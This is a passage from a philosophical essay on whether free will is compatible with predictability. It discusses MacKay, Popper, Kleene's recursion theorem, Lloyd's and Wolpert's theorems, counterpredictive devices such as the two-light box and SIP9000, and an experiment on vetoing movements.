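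The first half of this helps the second reading of MacKay, because truth now varies with whether the observer speaks, and within either world it is the same for everyone. The second half fails, because if the woman's brain is not in state B, it is in some other state, say B′. If determinism holds in that world too, B′ fixes what she will do, and a third scientist watching both of them could work it out. The premises about B leave her breakfast open only in the sense that they don't cover what she does when her brain is in another state. The appeal to what nobody can undo also applies in both worlds, since nobody can change B′ once it has happened, just as nobody could change B.

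Coghill makes nearly the same objection to the philosopher Christian List. List argues that one psychological state can correspond to several physical states, and that these may lead to different acts, so an agent can have real alternatives even though physics is deterministic. Coghill answers that the agent is in only one of those physical states, and that this state determines what happens next. The answer applies equally to the woman who has heard the prediction.

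So the argument supports the second reading. There can be one truth about what the woman will eat, even though she may be unable to have a correct belief about it. MacKay's claim about her assent holds when her choice depends on what she believes about the prediction, but his claim that she isn't missing any knowledge does not.

### Unpredictability to oneself and freedom

J. McDermott took MacKay to be saying that people are free because they do not yet know what they will do. Norman replies that MacKay's point was about what exists, not what anyone knows, and that the chooser cannot know the prediction because there is no true prediction for her to know. This defence depends on there being no such prediction. If there is a true prediction but she cannot be told it without invalidating it, whether that has anything to do with freedom is a separate question.

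A chooser is not free just because a prediction can be true for observers without binding her. Suppose a nervous pianist will play a hard passage correctly unless someone tells her that she will, in which case she will fumble it. The prediction that she will play it correctly is true only if she doesn't hear it. She is in no better position to believe it than the woman is to believe the prediction about the porridge, but she does not fumble freely. A simple machine that prints the opposite of whatever number it receives would also make a prediction of its output false by receiving it.

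A choice can be free even if the chooser believes a prediction of it. Coghill, for example, can believe that he will leave the beans off his breakfast, and leaving them off is still his own choice. Fink similarly argues that nobody would say a decision becomes less free as observers get better at forecasting it.

Some philosophers have proposed a different connection, which they call "take-it-or-leave-it control". An agent with this control responds to a revealed prediction according to what else she learns. Suppose the woman reads that she will take porridge. If she also discovers that the writer is trying to manipulate her, she takes prunes. She may do the same if she learns that her taste for porridge came from an advertising campaign and decides she does not want to be governed by it. If she finds nothing of the kind, she may have the porridge. A deterministic mechanism could produce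 all of these responses. The contrary machine lacks this control because it can never fulfil a prediction revealed to it, and a machine that always fulfils such predictions lacks it too.

The proposal covers the woman both when she goes along with the prediction and when she rebels. It is incomplete, because an engineer could build a machine that does what is predicted on Tuesdays and the opposite on other days. That machine's response also varies with a further condition, yet it is no freer than the other two. The condition has to count for the agent as a reason, as manipulation does for the woman. This brings the idea close to a familiar compatibilist view, on which people act freely when their conduct responds to reasons. A revealed prediction then gives the agent one more thing to respond to. The pianist's slip is not a response to reasons, since her fingers slip whatever she thinks of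 the person who made the prediction.

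## Popper and the limits of a machine's knowledge of itself

MacKay's observer could calculate without limit, and a problem arose only when he showed the chooser his result. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science whom MacKay credited with the point about correcting a prediction, had asked the more basic question of how much a calculating machine can find out about its own future.

Popper's paper "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics" came out in 1950. The catalogue of his papers at the Online Archive of California describes it as an expanded version of a November 1948 talk. Many physicists then believed that quantum mechanics had introduced indeterminism into physics. Popper wanted to show that classical physics had an indeterminism of its own, and Ismael remarks that he was playing down the novelty of the quantum kind.

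### Predictors and their tasks

Popper replaced Laplace's intelligence with a calculating machine he called a predictor. It obeys classical mechanics and leaves a permanent record, such as holes in a tape, which people can read as a forecast. According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper gave the predictor all the laws of physics and the ability to carry out every relevant calculation. But it is a physical object and belongs to the system whose future it has to predict, so Popper was asking about embedded predictability.

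Each predictor gets a prediction task, which states what it has to predict, for what time, and how precisely. A typical task would be to say where a comet will be at noon next Friday, to the nearest kilometre. Stating the precision makes the test fair, because no machine can write down a position to infinitely many decimal places, and failing to do so would prove nothing.

Popper granted that for any single event, someone could in principle build a predictor that would forecast it. But he gave three arguments that no predictor could forecast all of its own future states.

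### A description that includes its own describing

To predict its own future, a machine needs a description of its present state. If it punches a complete description on its tape, which is part of the machine, the description must also cover the newly punched holes, and that takes more holes. The hero of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has the same problem with his autobiography. After a year of writing, he has covered only the first day of his life, so he has 364 more days to describe than when he began.

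This seems to show that no machine can hold a complete description of itself. But there is one important kind of complete self-description that a machine can have. In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain the whole of its own source code. The program does not need to contain a full copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. It needs only a part that it can use twice, once as an instruction and once as material. An English example works in the same way:

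> Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out exactly the text above. In the programming language Python, two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the program with a gap marked by %r. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. The output is the same two lines, character for character.

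Kleene's theorem covers much more than printing. Let t be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and some data w. Then there is a program R such that, for all data w,

R(w) = t(R, w).

So R does to its own text whatever t does to any text. If t counts letters, R counts its own letters, and if t looks for programming errors, R looks for errors in R.

The proof uses a mechanical rule, S, for building programs. For any program p that takes two inputs, S(p) is the text of the program "on data w, run p on p and w". Let q be the program that, given x and w, works out S(x) and passes that text and w to t. Let R be S(q). Given w, R runs q on q and w. Then q works out S(q), which is R, and passes R and w to t. There is no endless regress, because R contains only q and rebuilds the rest of its text using S.

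The mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea in the 1940s to design a machine that builds copies of itself. The machine carries a blueprint of all its parts except the blueprint itself. It follows the blueprint to build a second machine, then copies the blueprint without interpreting it and puts the copy inside the new machine.

Part of Popper's argument still holds, because a program's source code normally stays the same while it runs, but its working memory changes. Suppose a machine has 1,000 memory cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and sets aside 900 of them for a record of all 1,000. The whole memory can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states but the record in only 2⁹⁰⁰, so most memory states cannot have a unique record. A machine therefore cannot keep a complete, current record of itself in every state it could be in.

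But a machine can often predict what it will do without such a record. A program could read its source code, check that every path through it ends by printing 1, announce that it will print 1, and then do so. Popper's tasks ask only for a stated precision, so this forecast completes one of them. (Whether a program can prove that its own proofs are reliable is a separate matter, which a result called Löb's theorem restricts.)

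### A question about the machine's next answer

Popper based his next argument on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system with basic arithmetic and a mechanical test for axioms leaves some arithmetical sentences undecided. Gödel built a sentence that is true if and only if the system does not prove it. Popper looked for a similar question about a predictor's future answers.

The simplest version uses a machine that can display "yes" or "no". Someone asks it whether the next word it displays will be "no". If it displays "yes", it is wrong, because the word was not "no". If it displays "no", it is also wrong, because the word was "no" and the correct answer was "yes".

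In *The Open Universe*, an article that shares its title with one of Popper's books, Ismael puts this question to a computer that holds everything people know. The question concerns an ordinary physical fact about a screen, though it looks like a logician's trick. Any other computer could answer it correctly, and so could this one at any other time.

Banning the question would not remove the difficulty, because the word on the screen has effects. A camera in the room may record it, or someone may read it out to a colleague. One could then ask the computer whether the camera will record the word "no", which raises the same difficulty without mentioning the computer's answer. Ismael argues that setting aside a few awkward statements cannot contain the problem, because the effects of the display keep spreading.

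A better response is to let the machine decline. If it stays silent or displays "I don't know", it makes no mistake, though it fails to give the correct answer, which was "no". Similarly, a consistent formal system neither proves nor disproves its Gödel sentence. The question "Will you do anything other than answer 'yes'?" covers refusals too. Both answers are again wrong, but a refusal is still not an error.

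Popper can accept this, because he claimed only that there are tasks the machine cannot complete, and a machine that declines has not completed its task. But the failure is narrow. Suppose the machine has a rule to refuse all questions of this kind. It can find the rule in its source code, work out that it will refuse, and write in a private log that the next word on its display will not be "no". The log is correct, so the machine can predict its own display. It cannot put that prediction on the display as its answer, however, because doing so would change what the display shows.

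### Information that is always out of date

Popper's remaining argument concerns the initial data. Suppose a second machine measures the predictor's state and sends it a report. Receiving the report changes the predictor's state, so the report describes the predictor as it was a moment earlier. A second report would be out of date for the same reason.

This argument is close to MacKay's about the chooser's brain and has the same weakness, that a report might already allow for its own effect. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, the physicist David Wolpert (2017) rejects the claim that a prediction can never account for the effect of learning it. He cites adaptive control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with controllers that adjust their settings as they act.

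A digital machine can avoid this problem more easily, because an old description of itself is enough if nothing unexpected happens in the meantime. Suppose a program starts at midnight and receives no input before noon. It can use Kleene's method to reconstruct its own source code, and so the exact state in which it started. Everything it does until noon follows from that state, including the work of reconstructing it, so the description is complete even though it is hours old.

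The program still has to do the calculation. If it simulates its own run step by step, and each simulated step takes at least one real step, the simulation can never get ahead of the run. At eleven o'clock, for example, it can't yet have simulated anything the program will do after eleven.

### What Popper took himself to have refuted

Popper made time central to his later argument in *The Open Universe*. According to the *London Review of Books* in its review, the book belongs to a mass of material he wrote while *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* was being translated. The material had reached its final form by 1962, but most of it stayed unpublished until the three volumes of the 1980s.

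The book argues against what Popper calls "scientific" determinism, the doctrine that a predictor inside a closed physical system can predict any future state of the system as precisely as anyone asks. Popper adds a condition he calls accountability, which requires that the predictor be able to calculate beforehand how precise the initial data have to be. Otherwise a forecaster who failed could always blame the measurements.

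Popper imagines two identically built calculating machines, one of which has to predict the other. If both go through the same steps at the same speed, the predictor cannot finish before the other machine, so its result comes too late to be a prediction. He also argues that nobody today can predict in full a scientific theory that people will first think of in the next century, because whoever predicted it would have thought of it today. Since new knowledge changes what people do, much of history is also unpredictable to the people living through it.

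The argument about the two machines assumes that the predictor has no shortcut. If one machine is going to count to a billion and then print "yes", the other can predict this from the program without counting. The argument about theories is sound but limited. If someone did calculate the contents of next century's physics journals, the forecast would be wrong only about the date of discovery.

Popper thought the limit on self-prediction also affected predictions of other systems. As Takács explains, Popper held that once a system learns of its predictor, its behaviour depends on what the predictor does, so the predictor must forecast itself to forecast the system. This is true if the system's response depends on the forecast, but if the system would do the same whatever it learned, the predictor can leave its own behaviour out of the calculation.

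On Takács's reading, Popper concluded that the universe as a whole is indeterministic. Takács defends the argument and holds that "scientific" determinism contradicts itself. But determinism requires only that an earlier state and the laws fix later states. Two identical machines could race to a draw in a deterministic world, and the draw would also be determined.

Takács answers that people should understand determinism as predictability. She argues that quantum mechanics explicitly contradicts full predictability, and that determinism without predictability has almost no content, because in a universe that never repeats itself one can always pair each event with whatever followed. Requiring the pairing to be law-like already answers the second argument. The first fails because a decision about how to use a word cannot show that the future is open. In the book, Popper separately discussed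 "metaphysical" determinism, the view that the future is fixed whether or not anyone can predict it, and gave other reasons for rejecting it.

### The halting problem and the cost of simulating oneself

Computer science can make Popper's point about time exact. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. *A Turing test for free will*, by the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), applies this result to decisions.

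Lloyd treats each decision-maker, or "decider", as a program with a number d. Given a description k of a problem, the decider answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, or runs for ever without deciding. Suppose a program could compute a universal predictor f, where f(d, k) is decider d's answer to problem k, or F if it never answers. One could then use f to build a new decider, g. Given k, g computes f(k, k), the predicted answer of decider k when the problem is its own number. It answers 0 if the result is 1, and answers 1 otherwise. Since g is a program, it has a number too, e. Given the problem e, g answers 0 if f predicts that it will answer 1, and answers 1 if f predicts anything else. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so no program can compute f.

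The proof rules out any single method that works for all deciders and all problems, but it does not show that any particular decision is unpredictable. In Lloyd's words, you can predict "what all deciders will decide some of the time". For example, at a restaurant in Santa Fe, Lloyd would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as he always did and as his wife knew he would.

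In *The limits of predictability*, Korolev argues that when forecasts can make themselves true, even Laplace's intelligence, with complete information about the present, could not decide some questions about the future. It would have to consult a more powerful intelligence, with abilities beyond those of any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

Real deciders have deadlines, so Lloyd gives each one a time limit T, which depends on the lengths of its program and the problem, and counts a failure to answer in time as a no. A universal predictor is then possible, because it can run any decider until the deadline. But Lloyd argues that no universal predictor can always finish within T. If one could, so could a program that reversed its answers. That program would itself be a decider, and when given its own number it would have to give the opposite of its own answer.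 Lloyd takes this method from a 1965 theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns.

Lloyd concludes that a decider cannot know her decision beforehand without in effect simulating the whole process, which takes at least as much effort as deciding. As he puts it, "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." This is more than he has proved. His theorem is about methods that work for every decider, and it implies only that such a method must sometimes be slow. Some decisions can be predicted more quickly. A program that counts to a billion and then prints "yes" could first read its source code, announce its answer, and then start counting. Similarly, a person who has never liked prunes can know that she will leave them at breakfast without simulating the whole meal.

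Lloyd presents his results as a mathematically precise form of suggestions by MacKay and Popper. His results are close to Popper's suggestion, since both concern what a machine can calculate about itself. MacKay's claim, by contrast, did not depend on any limit to what his observer could calculate.

The paper ends with a test that deciders give themselves. They ask whether they make decisions, whether a computer could in principle simulate their reasoning, whether they can model themselves and others, and whether they can predict their own decisions. Anyone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe they have free will, though Lloyd leaves open whether that belief is true. He thinks a thermostat fails because it cannot model itself, and that a phone's operating system might pass.

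### Wolpert's theorem

In an earlier paper, *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert traces limits on inference to the fact that a device making inferences about the universe is part of it. These limits would hold under any laws of physics and with any amount of computing power, even for a machine that could solve the halting problem.

Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, and u one of them. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X(u) gives how the device is set up, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function Y(u) gives its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be the quantity to be inferred, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is 1 when Γ(u) = γ and −1 otherwise.

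The following toy world, adapted from Wolpert's examples, has three possible histories.

| History | Question in the device | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it be cloudy? | Yes | Cloudy |
| b | Will it be clear? | No | Cloudy |
| c | Will it be cloudy? | No | Clear |

The device infers the state of the sky, because its answer to each question is correct in every history in which someone asks that question. Wolpert points out that the definition is broad, since a device can satisfy it with answers that are right by accident.

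Wolpert's theorem is that every device fails to infer at least one quantity. To prove it, let Γ be the device's own conclusion, Y. To infer Y, the device needs a setup for the value −1, which corresponds to the question "Will your answer be no?" In every history u with that setup, the answer must be 1 if Y(u) = −1 and −1 if Y(u) = 1, so Y(u) = −Y(u). Neither 1 nor −1 equals its own negative, so no such setup exists.

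This is a diagonal proof, like Turing's, and it turns Popper's Gödel-type question into a theorem that uses no arithmetic. The device doesn't need to be able to refer to itself. Suppose it is asked a question at ten o'clock and has to answer by eleven. Under the laws, all the states of the universe at eleven in which it answers yes evolve into a set of states at noon. The device is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside this set. This question is about the world at noon, but the device cannot answer it correctly.

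Laplace could not solve the problem by adding a second intelligence to answer what the first could not, and a third to choose between them. The whole group would count as one device, and the theorem would apply to it. The device would fail even if it gave its answer after the event, or if someone had written the correct value into its program beforehand.

The theorem assumes that the device always answers yes or no, so a machine that may decline to answer will fail to infer its own conclusion without ever being wrong about it. Another device may be able to infer what this one cannot. Wolpert says that Laplace was wrong, "depending on how precisely one interprets" him, and the qualification matters because Laplace's intelligence was outside the universe. The theorem is relevant to the woman at breakfast only if what she eats depends on the device's answer. If it does not, the proof does not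 rule out the device predicting her breakfast every day.

### Whether computing cost matters

Ismael finds Lloyd's argument "rather peculiar". Suppose the woman had a device that could simulate her deliberation in a second, and it displayed "porridge" before she had chosen. The result would become an input to her decision, and she could use it to do the opposite. A faster device would only give her the information sooner, and a solution to the halting problem would not change her position either. On this view, it also does not matter whether the predictor or the predicted calculates faster.

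Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, reach a similar conclusion about speed, using an example in which the prediction is concealed. John Smith, a cook, knows how to make thousands of breakfasts. One morning he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists had scanned his flat and his brain and locked the data in a safe with a computer to simulate him. If the simulation finishes before breakfast, they can show him that they knew what he would make. If it finishes a week later, they can open the safe and show him that the same data led to the same omelette. Krumm and Müller argue that if the result threatens his freedom in one case, it also does in the other, so the speed of the simulation is irrelevant.

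They think he should ask whether the computer had to represent his memory of his wife to get the right answer. If it did, he can still regard his thoughts as the source of the omelette, because the computer had to reproduce them. They conjecture that this holds for most computations but have not proved it.

The computation that self-prediction requires may explain why people rarely know their decisions in advance, and so part of why they feel free, which is what Lloyd wanted to explain. But Ismael is right that a better computer would remove this ignorance, and the woman would still have to choose her breakfast. Ismael's own explanation of the feeling is that people can defy any prediction they hear, though, as with Coghill and his beans, they may not want to.

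## Systems built to falsify any prediction they are shown

A very simple machine can falsify any prediction of its behaviour that it is shown. Ismael calls such a system a counterpredictive device, and gives the example of a box with a green light and a red light. The box flashes red if it is shown the prediction that it will flash green, and green if it is shown the prediction that it will flash red.

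### A box with two lights

The box is a deterministic machine with two possible inputs and two possible outputs, and each input leads to exactly one output. An electrician could build it from a battery, two lamps and a switch, crossing the wires so that the switch position marked "green" lights the red lamp. A program could do the same by taking a prediction p, either 0 or 1, and printing 1 − p. Ismael suggests that anyone who doubts such a device could exist in a deterministic world ask whether Newton's equations allow a table-top version, which they do.

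The box does not understand its input. If a child plays with the switch, the lamps respond in the same way even though nobody has predicted anything. The input counts as a prediction only when someone sets the switch according to what they think the box will do. Ismael adds that a more sophisticated system, which determinism does not rule out either, could recognise predictions in many forms and defy them only when that suited its other aims.

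Takács describes a version based on an example by the philosopher Richard Holton. A supercomputer called SIP9000 must predict whether a blue or a red bulb will be lit at noon. It knows all the laws of physics, exactly how the device works and what the device is for, and it has as much computing power as it needs. At 11:59 it must press a blue or a red button to record its prediction. A circuit called the "Negator" detects which button SIP9000 pressed and lights the other bulb at noon. SIP9000 is wrong every time, although a passer-by who saw it press the button could name the right bulb without calculating anything.

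In a deterministic world, the complete state at eleven o'clock and the laws of nature together entail which bulb will be lit. It seems a machine given both could deduce the answer, but any answer it announces will be false.

Ismael compares this with a time travel puzzle from the philosopher of physics John Earman. A rocket is programmed to fire a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on, and the switch turns on if a sensor detects the probe arriving. If the rocket fires the probe, the sensor detects it and the rocket does not fire, but if the rocket does not fire, the sensor detects nothing and the rocket fires. The usual response is that in any consistent history some part of the equipment fails, just as a time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather slips on a banana peel. These accidents would have to be built into the world from the beginning. Ismael thinks it would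 be surprising if ordinary deterministic physics, without travel into the past, needed such accidents.

The SIP9000 case requires no accident. SIP9000 presses blue, the red bulb lights, and all the equipment works as designed. This history is consistent and contradicts only the assumption that SIP9000 would be right.

### Three equations for two unknowns

Takács also sets out the puzzle as Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers formulated it in 2010. At time t₁, a predictor must say which of two actions, 0 or 1, another system will perform at a later time t₂. The prediction P is correct if it equals the action A. The prediction is a physical event, such as a digit on a slip of paper, and the other system reads it before acting. If that system is counterpredictive, it does the opposite of what was predicted, so A = 1 − P. A correct prediction would then require P = 1 − P, which is true only if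 P is one half, so neither 0 nor 1 can be correct.

A predictor outside the universe does not have this problem. Let U₀ be the initial state of the universe. In a deterministic universe, U₀ fixes both the digit on the slip, P, and the action, A, so P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀) for some functions g and h. The outside predictor's conclusion, P*, is not an event in the universe, so U₀ does not fix it.

| | Predictor outside the universe | Predictor inside the universe |
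|---|---|---|
| What the slip says | P = g(U₀) | P = g(U₀) |
| What the other system does | A = h(U₀) | A = h(U₀) |
| The task | P* = A | P = A |
| Unknowns | P, A and P* | P and A |

The outside predictor has three equations for three unknowns, so it can work out P and A from the first two and then set P* equal to A. The inside predictor has three equations but only two unknowns. The first two equations fix P and A, and the third also requires them to be equal.

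P and A may be equal, since a system with more equations than unknowns can still have a solution. The equations x = 2, y = 2 and x = y have a solution, but x = 2, y = 3 and x = y do not. Determinism alone does not guarantee that P and A will match. Clairaut's calculations hardly affected the comet, but the box's output depends entirely on the prediction and always differs from it.

Suppose SIP9000 finds no answer that works and presses blue by default. An outside predictor can work out that SIP9000 will do this and that the red bulb will then light. SIP9000 can work this out too but, like the machine with the private log, it cannot announce the answer without making it false. *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens 2022) makes the same point and adds that refusing to answer, or choosing at random, would also be a failure to predict correctly.

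### When the device works out the prediction for itself

In the version that the philosopher Michael Scriven published in 1965, the device can falsify even a concealed prediction. The device, which may be a person who wants to be unpredictable, has the same data and methods as the predictor, so it works out what the predictor will conclude and does the opposite.

Scriven inferred that the data either imply a false prediction of the device's action or imply no prediction at all. This does not follow. In a deterministic world, complete data and the laws entail both what the predictor will conclude and what the device will do. Scriven's argument shows at most that the predictor cannot correctly deduce the device's action. That is a limit on what a physical system can do, and the action still follows from the data and laws.

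A device cannot use Scriven's method against the outside predictor in the table, because that predictor's conclusion, P*, is by definition equal to the device's action, A. A device that did the opposite of P* would have to do the opposite of what it does, which is impossible.

In 1966 David Lewis and J. S. Richardson raised another objection to Scriven, who had assumed that the predictor and the device could both have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to follow the device's calculation to the end to know what the device will do, but that calculation includes a reconstruction of the predictor's. Suppose each side needs one minute more than the other has. If the device has ten minutes, the predictor needs eleven, but if the predictor has eleven, the device needs twelve. Whatever time one side has, some longer time would be enough for the other, but no pair of times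 is enough for both.

In 1971, I. J. Good also treated the problem as one of speed. If each side keeps revising its answer in response to the other's, the one that calculates faster has the advantage.

As Ismael objected to Lloyd, speed stops mattering once the predictor has to reveal its prediction. The Negator reverses a signal without calculating anything. However long SIP9000 spends calculating, the wrong bulb will light, because pressing the button helps cause what the bulbs do. SIP9000 could be right only by pressing the button too late for the circuit to respond, and an announcement that comes too late for anything to react to it is hardly a prediction. The objection from calculating time therefore succeeds against Scriven's version but not against the box.

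### Turing's theorem and the outside predictor

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers argues that the puzzle arises even if the predictor is outside the universe. In Takács's summary, he reasons that an outside predictor must also use some method to predict events from the initial state and the laws. If that method can be run inside the universe, the universe can contain a device that runs it and does the opposite of what it predicts. The outside predictor will then be wrong about that device, even though the predictor reveals nothing and has no effect on the universe.

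Gijsbers models his argument on Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem. His device plays the same role as Lloyd's decider, which reverses whatever the universal predictor concludes about it.

Gijsbers's proof shows that no single method gives the correct value of P* for every system. This is compatible with the table, where the outside predictor always succeeds, because the equations show only that a correct value exists, not how to calculate it.

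Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but denies that it explains all cases of the puzzle. He argues that everything remains decidable in some clear cases, such as that of SIP9000 and the bulbs. There, an outside predictor who knows about the default can work out in two steps that SIP9000 will press blue and that the red bulb will therefore light. Rummens also points out that Gijsbers's device cannot respond if the outside predictor changes its method. The device has no information about that predictor, so it goes on doing the opposite of what the old method would predict, and any defiance of the outside predictor is unintentional. He thinks the conditions of the example are too artificial to tell us much about how people respond to predictions of their behaviour.

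Rummens is right about this because the two claims put "every" and "some" in a different order. Gijsbers shows that for every method there is some device about which it is wrong. In the puzzle about the box, a single device makes every predictor connected to it wrong, whatever method the predictor uses. If a device acts by a fixed time, an outside predictor can also find out what it will do by simulating it up to that time. Rummens concedes to critics of the table that it is unclear what powers an outside predictor is supposed to have, and says this may be a good reason to drop the concept.

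### Whether the impossibility needs an explanation

In the 2019 paper that describes the box, Ismael's solution is that no predictor inside the universe could know the universe's total state and so deduce what the box will do. Deery and Nahmias similarly argue that an event may have causes that could not yet have affected the person trying to predict it.

In *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, Garrett and Joaquin (2021) reply that the puzzle can be resolved without denying that such a predictor is possible. They imagine a being that receives information directly from the future instead of calculating. If it tells the device what the device will do, the same difficulty arises, even if the world is not deterministic. In a simpler example, a man says that he correctly predicts you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow, and that because you have heard this you will choose not to. He has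 contradicted himself, and we can see this without a theory about what predictors can know.

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, agrees that the situation is logically impossible but still wants an explanation, much as mathematicians who have proved a theorem often look for another proof that shows why it is true. Dorst asks the reader to imagine being the predictor. If your future contains a counterpredictive device, what stops you now from knowing the initial conditions and the laws and calculating correctly?

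He illustrates the question by supposing that God wrote down everything that would ever happen, in plain English, on a stone tablet that you find in your garden. You look up which light the device will turn on, and someone feeds your answer into the device. If the tablet is true and the device works, you must have misread "red" as "green" or the reverse, however many times you checked.

Dorst also objects to Ismael's solution. A predictor that cannot know it has the total state might still guess the state correctly, and the puzzle would arise again. This is a good objection, because the box reverses a lucky guess just as it reverses a proven result. Dorst instead defends a solution that Ismael proposed in her 2016 book *How Physics Makes Us Free* and later gave up. On this view, the laws of nature summarize everything that happens, including the predictor's failure. The predictor cannot know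 the laws when it makes its prediction, because they partly depend on what the box does next.

But another explanation makes no assumption about what laws are. In a digital world, SIP9000 could have, perhaps by luck, a complete and correct description of the world's state at eleven o'clock, including its own. To find out which bulb will light, it has to find out which button it will press, and that depends on the result of its calculation. If it simulates the world step by step, the simulation cannot get ahead of the world, so at 11:59 it has not yet reached the button press. If it uses a shortcut, obtains a result in time and presses the matching button, the other bulb lights and the result is wrong. A calculation that controls the button therefore cannot be both correct and finished in time, even with perfect data.

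The tablet has a similar explanation. If you read it correctly and someone passes on your answer, any prediction it contains about the light will be false. You have no reason to expect your eyes to fail. If you and the device are both reliable, no tablet that you consult in this way can be true.

### From the paradox to indeterminism

Takács draws a much stronger conclusion. She argues that the paradox refutes "scientific determinism", and that this removes the greatest obstacle to free will. In her main proof, she supposes that there is a predictor that is correct about every event, so that Pₙ = Eₙ for all n, where Pₙ is the prediction of event Eₙ. But the Negator produces an event for which Pₙ ≠ Eₙ. This is a contradiction, so there is no such predictor.

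The proof is valid, and it refutes embedded predictability if the predictor must reveal its predictions. It would refute determinism only if determinism implied that such a predictor could exist. Takács makes this connection by defining determinism as predictability. But in her own thought experiment, she guarantees SIP9000 that the universe is fully deterministic, and nothing that happens at noon casts doubt on that guarantee. The Negator is a small deterministic machine, and the proof depends on its working reliably.

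Takács's second argument, based on MacKay, is about an agent who predicts himself. In it, Peter's brain works as mechanically as a computer, and a monitor shows him a correct calculation of what he will decide. Let L be the laws, S a description of his brain, and P the decision that follows from L and S. Reading the monitor gives Peter new information and changes his brain. Takács adds this information to S to get a stronger premise, S′, and concludes that L and S′ lead to a different decision, P′. She infers that Peter can never calculate his own decision in advance.

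Adding a premise to a valid argument never removes its conclusion. If L and S entail that Peter will choose porridge, then L, S and any further fact also entail it. So if he reads the monitor and chooses prunes, L and S did not entail porridge. S was incomplete because it left out the monitor and what it was about to show him. A complete description would include both, and together with the laws it would entail the choice he makes after reading.

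The change in Peter's brain may also leave his decision as it was, as with Coghill and his beans.

Following Gijsbers, Takács also concludes that even an omniscient predictor can never predict a deterministic system. Turing's proof does not support this, just as Lloyd's use of the proof did not show that a particular decision is unpredictable.

Others have resisted drawing conclusions about free will from the paradox. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) tries to disprove the claim that a deterministic universe is fundamentally unpredictable even to someone who knows its initial state and laws perfectly. The equations in the table support his position for a predictor outside the universe, but not for one that has to announce its answer to the box.

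### Resignation

Ismael learned of the puzzle from a paper by Holton, who used it against resignation, the attitude that there is no point in trying to influence the future. Determinism alone gives this attitude little support, because people's efforts are among the causes of what happens. Predictability seems to support it more. If a student could know for certain that she will fail Friday's exam, she might see no reason to study for it.

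Counterpredictive behaviour shows that an agent cannot always know in advance what will happen to her. Suppose a student will fail if nobody tells her anything, but would study hard and pass if she read that she was going to fail. Then nobody can show her a correct prediction that she will fail. The general claim that the outcome can be known in advance gives her no reason to give up, because reading the prediction would change the outcome.

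This answers the general argument for resignation but does not cover every case. A different student might read the prediction, lose heart, stop working and fail as a result. The prediction would be correct only because she had resigned herself to it, so it would be a poor reason to give up. A third student might be so far behind that she would fail however hard she worked. Giving up on this exam may be sensible for her, and the possibility of building a contrary box does not change that.

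### Cancelling a movement after the brain has begun to prepare it

Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, asks whether a person could adopt the box's policy. Suppose someone with full knowledge of the laws and the initial conditions tells you what you will do. Ismael expects most people to say that they could make it their policy to do the opposite, and that nothing would stop them from carrying it out.

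Anyone who tries to falsify a prediction about their own action needs enough time between hearing the prediction and acting. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2016), Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues measured how much time people need to cancel a simple movement. Participants played against a computer, trying to earn points by pressing a button whenever they chose, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The researchers had trained the computer to recognise the readiness potential, a signal that builds up over roughly the last second before a spontaneous movement. When the computer detected this build-up, it showed the player a stop signal.

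Players could still cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun if the stop signal appeared more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would start. If it appeared later, they began to move anyway. So a person can act against a prediction of this kind only if the gap between t₁ and t₂ is at least about 200 milliseconds. In the last 200 milliseconds before the movement, it is like MacKay's sneeze, and the player can't falsify a prediction of it.

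The experiment is only a partial test of counterpredictive behaviour. The rules of the game told players what to do when they saw the stop signal, so they may have obeyed it as drivers obey a red light, without trying to prove a prediction wrong. The computer also relied on recognising a typical pattern and did not have a complete description of anyone's brain. When a player stayed still after a stop signal, the signal may have been a false alarm.

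## Predictions that stay true when announced

Coghill hears that he will leave the beans off his breakfast, and leaves them off. The box with two lights falsifies every prediction it is shown. Whether a revealed prediction can be correct therefore depends on how the agent responds to it. Let p be the announced prediction and f(p) what the agent does after hearing and believing it. The announcement is correct if

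p = f(p).

A solution of this equation is a self-consistent prediction, one that comes true given its own effect on the agent. Mathematicians call it a fixed point of f.

### Yes-or-no acts

If 0 stands for no and 1 for yes, there are only four possible responses.

| Response | After hearing "no" | After hearing "yes" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant no | No | No | "No" |
| Constant yes | Yes | Yes | "Yes" |
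| Conformity | No | Yes | Both |
| Negation | Yes | No | None |

The contrary box belongs in the last row.

The table does not cover what the agent does if nobody announces a prediction. This may differ from what the agent does after any of the announcements, as with the woman who takes porridge unless she hears a prediction.

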